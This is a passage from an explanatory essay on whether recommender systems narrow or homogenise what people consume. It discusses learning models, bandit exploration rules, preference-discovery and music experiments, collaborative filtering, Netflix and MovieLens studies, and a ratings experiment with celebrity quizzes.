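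The Amazon effects are very small, though. Steps were only 0.009 standard deviations shorter for each standard deviation further into a reader's history, and 0.040 standard deviations shorter for each standard deviation increase in the previous rating. Amazon's own recommendations may also have contributed to both effects. Gong and colleagues therefore ran an experiment without recommendations or signs of popularity, in which 250 people each chose 15 book synopses from a grid of 225. The corresponding effects in the experiment were 0.195 and 0.335.

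The layout may have inflated the first of these, because the grid placed similar books side by side and clicking on a nearby square takes little effort. But convenience does not explain why people moved farther after a synopsis they disliked. Together with the camera data, this is fairly strong evidence for the learning rule, though the evidence that the rule narrows people's reading much outside the laboratory is weaker.

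The model's assumption of risk aversion has less support. Schulz and colleagues found that customers were drawn to restaurants they were uncertain about, and Gong and colleagues report the same for books. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants favoured the more uncertain option when their overall uncertainty was low, but not once it passed a threshold. Someone who seeks out uncertainty, perhaps to learn, has a negative γ. In the four-item example, a user with γ below −4/3 would leave the neighbourhood even after the good experience. The narrowing that follows good experiences is therefore better supported than the extra narrowing from caution, since it also occurs in risk-neutral users.

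### Similarity on more than one dimension

On the circle, an item can only be nearer or farther, whereas cameras can be alike in zoom and very different in price. Hodgson and Lewis estimated separately how quickly the lessons fade along each attribute. Their estimates imply the following correlations, for the part of value that depends on attributes, between two cameras that differ by one standard deviation in a single respect:

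| Attribute that differs | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Display size | 0.92 |
| Resolution | 0.79 |
| Zoom | 0.74 |
| Log price | under 0.01 |

A shopper who likes one camera has therefore learned something about cameras with very different displays, but almost nothing about cameras in another price range. If she chose based on what she had learned, her choices would cluster in price but vary freely in display size, so they would look narrow to someone measuring price but not to someone measuring display size.

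Extra dimensions also change how easily a user can keep choosing similar items. On the circle, each item has only two immediate neighbours, so she soon runs out of close matches, and the twentieth item in an unbroken row is 19 steps from the first. On a grid with four attributes, an item away from the edges has eight immediate neighbours, so she can continue much longer without moving far from where she started. But she also has more directions in which to move away, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

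Distances between items tend to be more similar when there are very many dimensions. Gong and colleagues used software to turn each book's synopsis into a list of 384 numbers. Two random books were 1.30 units apart on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.09, and consecutive choices were 1.17 apart, or 10% closer. On the circle, by contrast, an immediate neighbour is about fifty times closer than a random item. When most books are about equally far apart, even a reader who sticks to one genre may seem to have narrowed her reading only slightly.

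People's judgements of similarity may also differ from the software's calculations. Gong and colleagues asked 248 people how different 22 of the books seemed, and their answers correlated at 0.54 with the computed distances. People may disagree with each other too. In *Measuring Human-perceived Similarity in Heterogeneous Collections*, Anderton, Metrikov and colleagues (2018) developed a way to estimate similarity from human judgements of things like films and foods, and found that people's tastes affected which items they thought were alike.

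A user learns according to her own sense of which items are similar. Someone who loves a particular director might watch a western, a thriller and a musical because he made all three. A platform that sorts films by genre would record her viewing as varied, although she has been choosing films she considers similar.

Platforms can make the opposite mistake too. Many of them treat two items as similar when the same users consume both, and *Do Similarity Measures Measure Similarity?* (2026) argues that such measures can reflect how active users are instead of what they like. Suppose that 100 of a service's 1,000 users each watch a random half of the catalogue, and the other 900 each watch a random 1%. Each film then has about 59 viewers. Any two films share about 25 viewers, nearly all of them heavy users, whereas they would share only three or four if watching one film were unrelated to watching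 the other. The platform would count the two films as similar, and anyone who watched both would seem to watch a narrower range of films than she does.

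## What short-sighted choice leaves untried

Aridor and colleagues made their simulated users myopic "for tractability", not because they had evidence that people choose this way. These users never watch a film because it may improve their later choices.

### What one trial is worth

Suppose a user divides the catalogue into two regions, familiar westerns and untried musicals. Every western is worth m to her, and every musical is worth the same amount, r, which she does not know. Her belief about r is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and she is indifferent to risk. Both regions contain more items than she will ever watch.

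If m is above zero, a myopic user never tries the other region, however many choices she has left. She compares m with 0 and picks the familiar item. She learns nothing about r from that item, so her next comparison has the same result.

A user who looks ahead counts the later choices too. A trial costs her m on average, because she gives up a sure m for something with an expected value of 0. But she then knows r, and if it is above m she can switch and gain r − m on every remaining choice. If it is below m, she goes back and loses nothing more. With T choices left, the trial is worth making when

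(T − 1) · E[max(r − m, 0)] > m

The expectation is the average improvement per choice, counting zero when the new region is no better. For this belief, it equals φ(m) − m · (1 − Φ(m)), where φ(m) is the height of the standard bell curve at m and 1 − Φ(m) is the chance that r is above m.

| m | Chance that the new region is better | Average improvement per choice | Choices needed for a trial to pay | Average total from 20 choices: never trying | Average total from 20 choices: trying first |
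|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.198 | 4 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 14 | 20 | 20.6 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.029 | 53 | 30 | 29.1 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.008 | 237 | 40 | 38.2 |

Sticking with what she knows is therefore a mistake for someone who is only fairly happy with it, but often sensible for someone who is very happy with it. At one film a week, 237 choices would take four and a half years. If a trial is worth making, she should make it early, because what she stands to lose from it stays the same while fewer choices remain that could benefit.

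The example also shows that users can fall short of the oracle through lack of information as well as myopia. With m = 0.5 and 20 choices, an oracle would get 14.0 points on average, compared with the myopic user's 10, and myopia accounts for most of the gap. With m = 1, the oracle would get 21.7, and about two thirds of the gap would remain even if the user planned perfectly. Aridor and colleagues compare myopic users with the oracle but not with users who plan, so their results do not separate the over-exploitation caused by myopia from that caused by lack of information.

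Exploring is more valuable when there are more untried regions. With two whose values are independent, the average gain over 20 choices at m = 0.5 rises from 3.3 points to about 5.6, because she can try the second if the first disappoints. She still needs at least four remaining choices for any trial to be worthwhile.

Real genres are less uniform, so she learns less about the rest from watching one musical. Suppose the values of items in the new region have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and she must decide after one trial. At m = 0.5 she needs 14 remaining choices instead of 4. With a correlation of 0.4, about what Hodgson and Lewis estimated for cameras with identical specifications, she needs 26. These figures are somewhat too high, because she could watch a second musical before giving up.

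### Rules for looking ahead

In a catalogue of thousands of items, the full calculation is unmanageable because each trial changes the value of every later one. Researchers usually study a simpler problem, the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. Each option, or arm, gives a reward that varies randomly around an unknown average, and a person learns about an option only by choosing it. *Regret* is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Researchers call myopic choice *greedy* choice.

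The *Gittins index* gives each option a score that includes the value of learning about it. The score is the guaranteed payoff per period that would make a user indifferent between taking that payoff forever and trying the option with the freedom to switch back to the payoff later. In the two-region example, if she valued each item at 95% of the one before it and her choices never ran out, the untried region's index would be about 1.16, and she would try that region whenever m was lower. Picking the option with the highest index is the best rule if she discounts the future at a constant rate and no option carries information about another. Learning spillovers violate the second condition, so the guarantee does not extend to a catalogue of similar films.

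Other rules are easier to follow. An optimistic user adds a bonus for uncertainty, which in the model of Aridor and colleagues means a negative γ. With m = 0.5, she would choose the untried region for any γ below −1. The takeaway customers whom Schulz and colleagues studied seemed to have a similar attraction to the unknown. In *Thompson sampling*, the user draws a random value for each option from her belief about it and picks the option with the highest draw. With m = 0.5, she would choose the untried region 31% of the time.

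Greedy choice has no safeguard against abandoning the better option after bad luck. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two options, one that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time. A greedy user tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher average. There is a 1% chance that the good option fails and the bad one succeeds on those first tries. The good option then has an average of zero and the bad one's average stays above zero, so she never tries the good one again.

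A little optimism does not solve the problem. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who each read all earlier reviews and then choose one of two products. It proves that nearly everyone can end up with the worse product, even if customers are moderately optimistic. A small share of strongly optimistic customers helps a great deal, because everyone else reads their reviews. But a viewer can't learn much about a film's idiosyncratic value from other people's reviews.

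A greedy user learns something about similar films from each one she watches, but this is not always enough to lead her to the best option. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when it is enough, for problems with a finite set of possibilities. Greedy choice is safe only if learning the true value of any inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. For example, if she knows that two options are worth 1 in total and finds that one is worth 0.3, she knows to switch. If this condition fails, there is a *decoy*, a possible state of the world in which the inferior option is the best one and has exactly the value she has been getting from it. Nothing she experiences while choosing that option can rule the decoy out.

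In the two-region example, a world where musicals are worth −1 is a decoy for one where they are worth 2, because westerns are worth m in both. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all problems where the only known structure is that nearby options have similar values, and a film catalogue is roughly such a problem. They prove that a greedy user has some chance of getting stuck for ever, but that chance may be tiny, and we can infer little from this about someone with only 20 choices.

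### When greedy choice is good enough

However, Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* that exploration matters much less when there are very many options. A short-sighted, or greedy, user may drop a good option that disappoints through bad luck, but will probably keep another that is nearly as good. Rules that deliberately explore keep choosing options that are clearly worse. With T choices, this argument applies once there are at least about √T options, which is only about 22 for someone who will watch 500 films.

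In simulations by Bayati and colleagues, a greedy rule that first picks a random subset of the options and ignores the rest performed best, beating both optimistic rules and Thompson sampling. In another test, which involved 8,000 successive choices and payoffs that depended on the situation as well as the option, ordinary greedy choice did well with 300 options and much worse with 8. The researchers also prove that, for options that either succeed or fail, the subset rule comes close to the lowest regret any rule could achieve.

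A user of a large catalogue has more than enough options to meet the condition on their number. The other conditions are harder to meet. Bayati and colleagues assume that all options look alike beforehand, that a fair number are close to the best, and that she can repeat a good one as often as she likes. Few people want to repeat a film, but she can repeat a genre, and for this reason Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) suggest treating each option as a category of items in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*. This leaves her with fewer options. If she thinks in terms of 20 genres and will watch 500 films, the number of genres is just below the threshold of 22.

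The most important condition is that "greedy" rules, as defined here, try every option in the chosen set once before they start to compare averages. Jedor and colleagues do this by scoring an untried option as infinitely good, whereas the myopic user in the two-region example scores it as 0 and doesn't try it. They also extend the argument to options arranged along a line, where options near the best one have similar values if their positions are similar. Their formula for the number of evenly spaced points to try, √(4/3 · T · ln T), gives about nine for a user with T = 20 choices. She would spend almost half her choices sampling the whole catalogue, so she would hardly be short-sighted in the sense used here.

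The mathematical guarantees are also uninformative over only a few hundred choices. When nobody knows how smoothly values change along the line, the bound for 500 choices allows a loss of more than 6,000 points even in a fairly smooth case, although each value lies between 0 and 1, so the loss cannot exceed 500. The case for greedy choice over a few hundred choices therefore rests on simulations.

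Bayati and colleagues also describe a sequential version, which stays with one option until its average falls below a set standard and then moves to a new one. This is closer to how someone might watch films, and it works about as well as the subset rule, but only if the standard is high enough. A viewer who leaves any genre that is only decent will eventually find a very good one, whereas a myopic user stays with anything that beats her low expectations of the alternatives.

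Strong starting beliefs can partly replace deliberate exploration, because a user whose expected favourites are scattered across the catalogue tries items from many parts of it as she works down her list. Short-sighted choice should therefore hurt her most when she wrongly rules out a whole genre before trying it.

### Tastes that stay undiscovered

Even someone who plans perfectly will leave some of her tastes undiscovered. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, show this with a consumer called Alice, who chooses among foods. A random selection is on offer in each period, along with a standby such as bread, whose value she already knows. One nibble of a food tells her exactly how much she likes it but nothing about any other food, so there are no learning spillovers. If a food looks worse than the alternatives, is on offer and is affordable, she tries it when

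what she expects to lose now < δ · what she expects to gain later

The number δ is the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one. Because she discounts the future, the gain on the right is limited even if she lives for ever, so some foods she might have liked never become worth a nibble. One of the researchers avoided celeriac for years because she expected it to taste bad, then tried it and enjoyed it.

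Alice is less likely to discover that she likes a food if she is impatient, cautious, poor or short of time, if the food is rare or expensive, or if she expects little from it. Her choices eventually settle, but not necessarily on what she would like best, so a viewer with steady habits may not know her own taste. Streaming makes learning easier in one respect, since a subscriber can watch ten minutes of a musical and stop, though ten minutes may not be enough for her to judge whether she likes musicals.

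Delaney and colleagues tested the theory online in February 2018 with 646 people. Participants had a budget of 3 or 6 units per round to spend on bread, worth 65 points a unit, and on ten invented fruits, worth between 50 and 80 points each. Each fruit had a fixed 25% or 50% chance of being on offer in a round. Participants started with a guess at each fruit's value, which could be off by up to 25 points in some groups and 49 in others. Buying one unit revealed the true value. Participants played 10 or 20 rounds, and their points were converted into real money.

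People with 20 rounds were 11 percentage points more likely to try a given fruit than people with fewer rounds, after adjusting for how often the fruit appeared. People also departed from the choice that looked best about 57% of the time in the first round but only 31% to 35% of the time in the last, when they could no longer use what they learned. Both results suggest some planning, because a myopic participant would ignore how many rounds were left.

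But the departures in the last round must be mostly mistakes, and mistakes probably explain many of the earlier ones too. If people were planning carefully, those with 20 rounds ahead should also have experimented more at the start than those with 10, but the two groups departed at almost the same rate in the first round, 58% and 57%. Some of the later decline may be due to practice.

Many participants stopped exploring before they had found all the fruits they would have preferred to bread. After 20 rounds, half had tried everything, and 58% had tried all the fruits that were actually better than bread. About a third had tried every fruit that initially looked better than bread but had missed at least one that was. That share was much the same after 10 rounds, so the extra rounds did not clearly help this group. Participants' beliefs also became too pessimistic, by 2 to 3 points on average,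 as the hot stove effect would predict. They still earned 85% of the possible points over 10 rounds and 90% over 20, but large losses were unlikely because bread was worth 65 and the best fruit at most 80.

### Choosing music for an hour

The experimenters assigned the fruits' values, so participants weren't discovering their own tastes. Researchers in Paris used music instead, in a study published in 2026. They asked 140 people, mostly students, to choose one of four styles in each of 50 rounds, listen to a one-minute sample and rate it out of 10. Of these, 68 chose among familiar styles (pop/rock, classical, rap/R&B and jazz/blues), and the other 72 chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia. Everyone received 15 euros and a recording of ten tracks selected using their own ratings, which gave them a reason to rate honestly.

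The researchers measured concentration by squaring each style's share of a person's choices and adding up the squares. The result is 0.25 if the person chooses all four styles equally often and 1 if they choose only one.

| Rounds | Familiar styles | Unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 13–25 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 26–50 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

People sampled first and specialised later, as someone who values information would. Picking at random for 12 rounds would give an average of about 0.31, so the group with unfamiliar music spread its early choices more evenly than chance. This looks like deliberate sampling and not just indecision, although a liking for variety could also produce it.

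The researchers then fitted a bandit model in which people learn their tastes, tire of repetition and explore at random. According to the model, people passed over the style with the highest predicted enjoyment 45% of the time when the styles were familiar and 62% when they were not. Choosing at random among four styles would give 75%. The model treats all this randomness as exploration, so its estimates may include lapses of attention and passing moods. Participants who scored highest on openness, a personality trait, had an estimated exploration rate five times that of the lowest scorers when the music was unfamiliar and 3.4 times when it was familiar.

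When the musical styles were familiar, people who explored more widely in the first 12 rounds gave higher ratings over the whole session, averaging 5.68 against 5.43 for the others. With unfamiliar styles, both groups averaged 4.87, partly because the explorers spent more time on Asian music, which they tended to like less. People chose for themselves how widely to explore, so the difference for familiar music may reflect the kind of person who explores rather than an effect of exploring.

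Even there, the benefit seems to have come at least partly from avoiding boredom. Ratings from the less exploratory listeners of familiar styles were 5.81 in rounds 13 to 25 but fell to 5.14 in the second half, while those from the more exploratory listeners held fairly steady. The simulations by Aridor and colleagues don't include this kind of boredom, so a tenth western is as enjoyable as it would have been if it came first. Boredom can break a narrow habit without any planning. In the two-region example, a myopic user who tired of westerns until the next one was worth less than zero would try a musical just because it looked better.

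## Shared value, personal taste and what a recommender can predict

A viewer who has never tried a musical can still learn about musicals from people who have. How much she learns depends on β, the weight on common value in the formula x(i,n) = v(i,n) + β · v(n). Aridor and colleagues present this formula as a simple picture of how predictable tastes are. In their model, other people's ratings can reveal the common part, v(n), but carry no information about the idiosyncratic part, v(i,n).

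If the two parts vary equally, the correlation between two users' values is β²/(1 + β²). The common part accounts for the same share of the variation in what items are worth to a user. Other people's experience can never explain more than this share, however many people the user asks. One friend's experience explains less, because it also reflects the friend's own taste. The table gives the figures for users who start with the same expectations.

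| β | Variation due to common value | Explained by one other user's value | Explained by the average of ten users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14% | 2% | 8% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 45% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 78% |
| 5 | 96% | 92% | 96% |

At β = 0, she could learn nothing from a million ratings about whether she will like a film, so she has to watch it to find out. At β = 5, one friend's opinion is almost enough to predict whether she will like it, so she has little reason to experiment. At β = 1, ten friends' opinions are nearly as informative as ten thousand, but half of the variation is still unexplained.

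A public ranking can be worth more than these percentages suggest. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2025), in *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces*, use the same split to calculate what a ranking is worth to people who start with no information about the items. Their formulas, rewritten in terms of β, show that a perfect ranking by common value provides β/√(1 + β²) of the gain from knowing each item's full value. This is 37% at β = 0.4, 71% at β = 1 and 89% at β = 2. With 200 films and β = 1, the top-ranked film is worth 2.75 to a user on average, and the film that suits the user best is worth 3.9.

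Someone who already has good reasons to expect more from some films than others would gain less from the ranking. The result also depends on unlimited supply. Besbes and colleagues show that if only one person can have each item, as with rented flats, a public ranking changes who gets the best ones but has no benefit on average.

Wine ratings give a rough estimate of β. Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds*, compared the ratings that 14 professional critics and 120 amateurs gave to 1,978 Bordeaux labels. The average correlation was 0.27 between two amateurs and 0.60 between two critics. If we read these correlations as β²/(1 + β²), β is about 0.6 for amateurs and 1.2 for critics.

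These values of β are probably too low, because careless or inconsistent rating reduces correlations even when people agree. The critics may simply be more careful. They also agreed with the amateurs (0.36) more than the amateurs agreed with each other. If everyone were responding to one common value and the critics followed it more closely, the correlation between the groups would be about 0.40, close to the observed figure.

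### How much users' choices overlap

Aridor and colleagues measure homogenisation by the overlap between two users' lists, using the Jaccard index. Two lists of 20 items drawn at random from 200 score about 0.05, and two lists with half their items in common would score 0.33.

In the simulations, overlap is highest with recommendations, lowest without them, and in between under the oracle. Overlap rises with β. As the similarity correlation ρ increases, overlap falls among users who receive recommendations and rises slightly among those who don't.

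The case of ρ = 0 shows most clearly why the three regimes differ, because users then learn nothing about one film from another and simply work down a list. Suppose also that their starting expectations vary as much as the true values vary around them (σ̄ = σ). The model's formulas then imply that two users who each watch 20 films out of 200 have about this many in common:

| β | No recommendation | Recommendation | Oracle |
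|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 11.2 | 8.8 |

Without recommendations, each user's list depends only on her own expectations, which are independent of other users'. Recommendations add the common values to everyone's expectations, so the lists become more alike. The oracle also adds the values particular to each user, which reverses part of this increase in similarity. At β = 1, the Jaccard index is about 0.05 without recommendations, 0.19 with them and 0.13 under the oracle.

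Some overlap is therefore desirable, because perfectly informed users would all watch a film that almost everyone would enjoy. Isolated users overlap too little because most of them never find out about that film. When ρ is above zero, they can discover it through a similar film, but Aridor and colleagues find that they tend to settle in different parts of the catalogue.

Users with recommendations overlap more than perfectly informed users would, because they know which films are good in general but not every film that would suit them. This extra overlap doesn't mean that the recommendations made them worse off, since they chose with more information than isolated users had. At β = 1, two isolated users share 2.6 fewer films than two perfectly informed users would, while two users with recommendations share 1.9 more.

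The effect of ρ comes from learning. Suppose the system sends Ana and Ben to the same highly rated area of the catalogue. If ρ is high, each of them soon learns which films there suit them and sticks to similar ones, so their lists diverge. Without recommendations, a high ρ probably raises overlap slightly, because people who come across an area with high common value tend to enjoy it and stay.

### Predicting personal taste from other people's choices

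The main objection to this argument is that real recommenders can predict much of what counts as idiosyncratic in the model. They use collaborative filtering, which bases predictions on what people with similar histories liked. A small table of star ratings shows how this can work even when people do not agree at all about which films are best.

| | Western 1 | Western 2 | Musical 1 | Musical 2 |
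|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Cara | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Dan | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Eve | 5 | ? | ? | ? |

Among the first four users, every film averages 3 stars, so a public ranking would be useless. But Eve gave Western 1 the same rating as Ana did, and if her tastes follow the same pattern, she will give the other films 4, 1 and 2 stars. The model assumes that users' personal tastes are unrelated to each other. In this table they are closely related, although they cancel out in the average.

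The simplest method is to find the users whose past ratings are most like Eve's and average their ratings of the film. Analytis and colleagues tested a version of this on the wine data, varying the number of advisers from the most similar person to the whole crowd. Critics' ratings predicted people's tastes better than amateurs' ratings did, and combining the two groups helped only a little. For most amateurs, though, the person with the most similar taste was another amateur, so someone with the right data can often find a particular amateur who is a better guide than the average critic.

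Another method finds a pattern behind the whole table. Each film gets a number for how far it leans towards westerns: 2, 1, −2 and −1. Each user gets a number for how much they like westerns: 1 for Ana, −1 for Ben, 0.5 for Cara and −0.5 for Dan. Every rating is then 3 plus the product of the user's number and the film's number. Subtracting 3 from every rating leaves a table of *rank* one, because every row is a multiple of the same row.

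Describing real tastes takes more than one number. *Collaborative Filtering with Information-Rich and Information-Sparse Entities* (2014) describes the *low-rank assumption*, under which each user and each film has a list of K numbers, where K is much smaller than the number of users or films. The predicted rating is the sum of the K products of each user number and the matching film number. The software finds the numbers that best fit the known ratings, so they need not correspond to genres or any other named feature.

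The assumption makes it possible to predict the missing ratings from those available. The MovieLens data described earlier have about 17.6 billion user-film pairs but only about 32 million ratings. *Learning to Recommend Using Non-Uniform Data* (2021) gives the number of unknowns in a low-rank table as roughly K times the combined number of rows and columns. With K = 20, MovieLens has under 6 million unknowns, fewer than the ratings available to estimate them.

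However, the low-rank table is only an approximation, and *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) notes that it nearly always loses some information. If Eve loves one western because she grew up where it was filmed, no pattern in other people's ratings will reveal this. Collaborative filtering can therefore predict only part of her idiosyncratic value.

### How much of taste is predictable at Netflix

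The predictable part seems to be large on Netflix. Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a low-rank model to the viewing of about two million American users over 35 days. The model had no genre labels, but it learned from the viewing data what titles have in common and placed *Despicable Me 4* close to *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and *Minions*.

They then used the model to simulate other ways of choosing recommendations. Compared with the current system, random recommendations would reduce the chance that a user watches anything on a given day by 16%, and showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce it by 12%. *Matrix factorisation*, a standard low-rank method of personalisation that Netflix used about ten years earlier, would reduce it by 4%. Showing the most popular titles therefore closes about a quarter of the gap between random recommendations and the current system, and matrix factorisation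 closes about three quarters.

This does not mean that three quarters of value is personal. People often find the most popular titles by themselves, so a list of them may add little even if everyone agrees they are good. The figures also measure whether people watched something, not how much they enjoyed it. Even so, the figures would be unlikely if other people's behaviour carried no information about personal taste.

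Predicting taste takes a lot of data. Zielnicki and colleagues tested whether their model could predict how viewing shifted when Netflix promoted some titles and not others. With data from only 1% of the two million users, the model scored nearly 60% lower than it did with all of them. A version that used descriptions and human tags did better until the researchers included about 30% of the users.

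A title with few viewers causes the same difficulty. In their model of the Netflix recommender, Aridor and colleagues assume that the system recommends a very popular title when it can't tell which less popular one a user would prefer. Better software can predict more from the same data, and in their experiment improvements over two months moved some viewing away from the biggest hits. Whether a user's taste is predictable therefore depends partly on the quality of the system.

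The objection changes the size of the 2020 result more than its direction. If a recommender could predict half the variance of each user's idiosyncratic values, two users in the example with β = 1 would share about 5.3 films on average, compared with 6.5 if it had only the common values and 4.6 under the oracle. Better prediction of personal taste makes users' lists less alike, but even perfectly informed users would share more films than isolated ones.

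### Ratings where people agree and where they don't

Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Stars*, tested experimentally whether other people's ratings help more when tastes agree. They recruited 2,279 online workers in the United States, half under 30 and half over 50. Each participant started with £2.50 and could either pay £1.70 to take one of two ten-question quizzes about celebrities, which paid 45p per correct answer, or keep the £2.50 and count zeros instead.

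In one market, everyone was better off with the same quiz. The easy quiz paid £3.90 on average in a pretest, and the hard one £2.40. In the other market, the better quiz depended on age:

| | Quiz for over-50s | Quiz for under-30s |
|---|---|---|
| Older participants | £4.00 | £2.38 |
| Younger participants | £2.46 | £3.89 |

The quizzes were named only by colour, so participants could not tell which was which. Some participants saw no ratings. Others took part one at a time, in sequences of 30, and saw each quiz's average rating and number of ratings from earlier participants in their sequence. The main comparison used the last 15 people in each sequence, who saw the most ratings.

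In the market where one quiz was better for everyone, ratings raised average earnings by 14%, and the share of quiz-takers who chose the easy quiz rose from 32% to 73%. In the market where the better quiz depended on age, ratings had no detectable effect on earnings. People followed the ratings about as often there, but the ratings averaged two opposite opinions.

Ratings also made that market less predictable. In some sequences most participants ended up choosing one quiz, and in others most chose the other. Later participants were more likely to choose the younger people's quiz if more of the early participants had been young. This pattern comes from only 14 sequences and is statistically clear only when the researchers analyse individuals instead of whole sequences. It suggests that people can end up choosing the same thing just because of who arrived first. Hiding each quiz's ratings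 until it had five ratings did not raise earnings.

Bohren and colleagues then tried two kinds of personalisation in the market where tastes differed. When participants saw separate average ratings from the two age groups, the last 15 participants in each sequence earned about 35p more than people without ratings. A personal recommendation, based on age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk, raised earnings by about 31p, and 91% of participants followed it. Both gains were close to the 43p gain from ordinary ratings in the market where people's tastes agreed.

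The algorithm matched more people to the right quiz than the separate ratings did, but the people it matched earned about 40p less. The researchers had trained it on people who chose to take a quiz, so it had no data on those who preferred to count zeros. It never advised anyone against taking a quiz, and some of the people it encouraged would probably have done better to keep their money. Film recommenders have a similar gap in their data, because they learn mostly from people who chose to watch a film.

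The experiment provides strong evidence that averaging opposite tastes destroys useful information and that separating them restores it. But the separation was easy because tastes differed only by age, and the researchers knew this. The algorithm ended up recommending to everyone the quiz for their age group. A film service has to work out from people's viewing histories which differences matter, and it may be wrong about users with short histories.

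Field data are consistent with this. *A Theory of Likes* (2024) cites Chen, Hitt, Hong and Wu (2021), who found that online ratings resolve uncertainty about quality better than uncertainty about personal fit. It also cites Sun's argument that the spread of ratings is informative. If a film has many five-star and many one-star ratings, a new viewer at least knows that people disagree about it.

### Whether users become broader or only more alike

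In the 2020 model, recommendations make users more alike and also broaden what each of them consumes. Anwar and colleagues simulated the two effects separately, measuring how far apart users are and how broad a typical user's consumption is. Genres are positions on a line, and an item's value to a user is its quality minus the distance between its genre and her favourite genre. Quality is common to all users, and the distance reflects personal taste.

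A thousand users each choose one item per round for 100 rounds, from a catalogue that grows to 510 items. They have only rough impressions of each item's quality and genre. Depending on the run, the recommender also shows them the item's true quality, its true genre, both, or a count of how many people have consumed it. One version of the count gives more weight to users with similar histories, whom the simulation identifies with a low-rank method.

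The two models give the most similar results for common value. When users in Anwar and colleagues' model learn each item's true quality, they choose good items even in genres some way from their favourite. Each person consumes a wider range of items, and people's choices become more alike. Both effects also occur when the recommender in the 2020 model reveals common values.

Recommendations based on past consumption also make users much more alike, but hardly change the range a typical user consumes. Most people's favourite genres are near the middle of the line, so items there get the most views and the system then recommends them more. Users with unusual tastes move towards the middle and consume a wider range than before, while those already in the middle consume a narrower range, and the two changes roughly cancel out on average.

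Weighting the counts by similar histories does not prevent this, so collaborative filtering does not necessarily bring out personal taste. Consistent with this, Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that basic matrix factorisation on Netflix would concentrate viewing on popular titles almost as much as showing everyone the same popular list. The current Netflix system concentrates viewing much less, so the problem seems to lie in particular methods rather than in personalisation itself.

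Perfect information has opposite effects in the two models. Anwar and colleagues' users consume a narrower range of items when they know both quality and genre, whereas users in the 2020 model consume a wider range under the oracle than on their own. This is probably because the models assume different kinds of taste. In Anwar and colleagues' model, each user has one favourite genre, and much of the variety in what she consumes comes from misjudging genres, which better information prevents. In the 2020 model, a user may like several unconnected parts of the catalogue, and better information helps her find the ones she has missed.

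The users in Anwar and colleagues' model also don't revise their impressions of similar items after consuming one. The model therefore leaves out the learning spillovers that make isolated users narrow in the 2020 model, so recommendations have less narrowing to undo. Each user also consumes about a fifth of the catalogue, so nobody can stay very narrow for long. For these reasons, the Anwar model's result about breadth is weak evidence against the 2020 model, but it shows that users can become more alike without becoming broader.

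The design of the recommender matters too. When Anwar and colleagues ranked each item's popularity only against others in the same genre, users still became more alike, but each consumed a much wider range of items. Their average utility was about the same as with ordinary recommendations based on past consumption. Another design steered users towards good items in unusual genres, which made each user's consumption more varied and less like other users'. But those users got only about as much utility as they would have without recommendations.

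## How a recommendation changes beliefs and choices

The simulated users in the 2020 model consider all 200 items before every choice, so a recommendation can help them only by giving them information about an item's value. Real users don't have the whole catalogue in mind, and may watch a recommended film simply because the recommendation brought it to mind.

A user's *consideration set* is the set of films she has in mind when she chooses. *Exposure* adds a film to that set, while *information* changes how much value she expects from it. Suppose she is about to watch a western from which she expects 1 point of value. If she has forgotten about a musical from which she would expect 2, seeing its poster is enough to change her choice without changing her beliefs. If she remembers the musical but expects 0 from it, the poster makes no difference, and she will switch only if she learns something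 that raises her estimate above 1.

Exposure alone can therefore lead her only to films that already look good to her, and it does not correct her mistaken beliefs. Information can lead her to a film she would otherwise have rejected.

*The Value of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme version of the exposure account, in which a user can work out how much she would like any film from its genre, actors and reviews, but cannot do this for thousands of films. Films would then have mostly what Nelson calls search qualities, and a recommender would only save her time.

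Some experiments rule out exposure effects by design. Participants in the quiz experiment by Bohren and colleagues always saw both quizzes, so ratings could help them only through information. On most websites, recommendations work through both exposure and information, and in other ways too. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?*, which reports a field experiment on a shopping recommender, lists easier navigation as another possible benefit.

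Comparing recommended films with other films does not separate these effects either. A good system recommends films that the user would like more than most other films, so she might have watched more of them even without the recommendations.

### The MovieLens experiment

Aridor and colleagues dealt with this problem by randomising films within each user's list. The 402 expectations discussed earlier came from the same experiment, which ran on MovieLens from 29 March to 31 October 2021.

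For each user, the team ranked the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings. They divided the list into groups of three, starting from the top, and randomly assigned one film from each group to a control set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a recommended set. This produced three sets of 250 films with almost the same predicted ratings.

At most once a day, a user who visited the site first answered a survey about ten films from the exposure-only and recommended sets. The survey showed only titles and posters, without predicted ratings or links. For each film she had not seen, she gave the rating she expected to give it and said how sure she was on a five-point scale.

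She then reached the homepage, where the top row showed eight "top picks" from the recommended set, with their predicted ratings. She could click any of them to see a trailer, a synopsis and the cast. The control films appeared in neither place, though she could still hear about them elsewhere.

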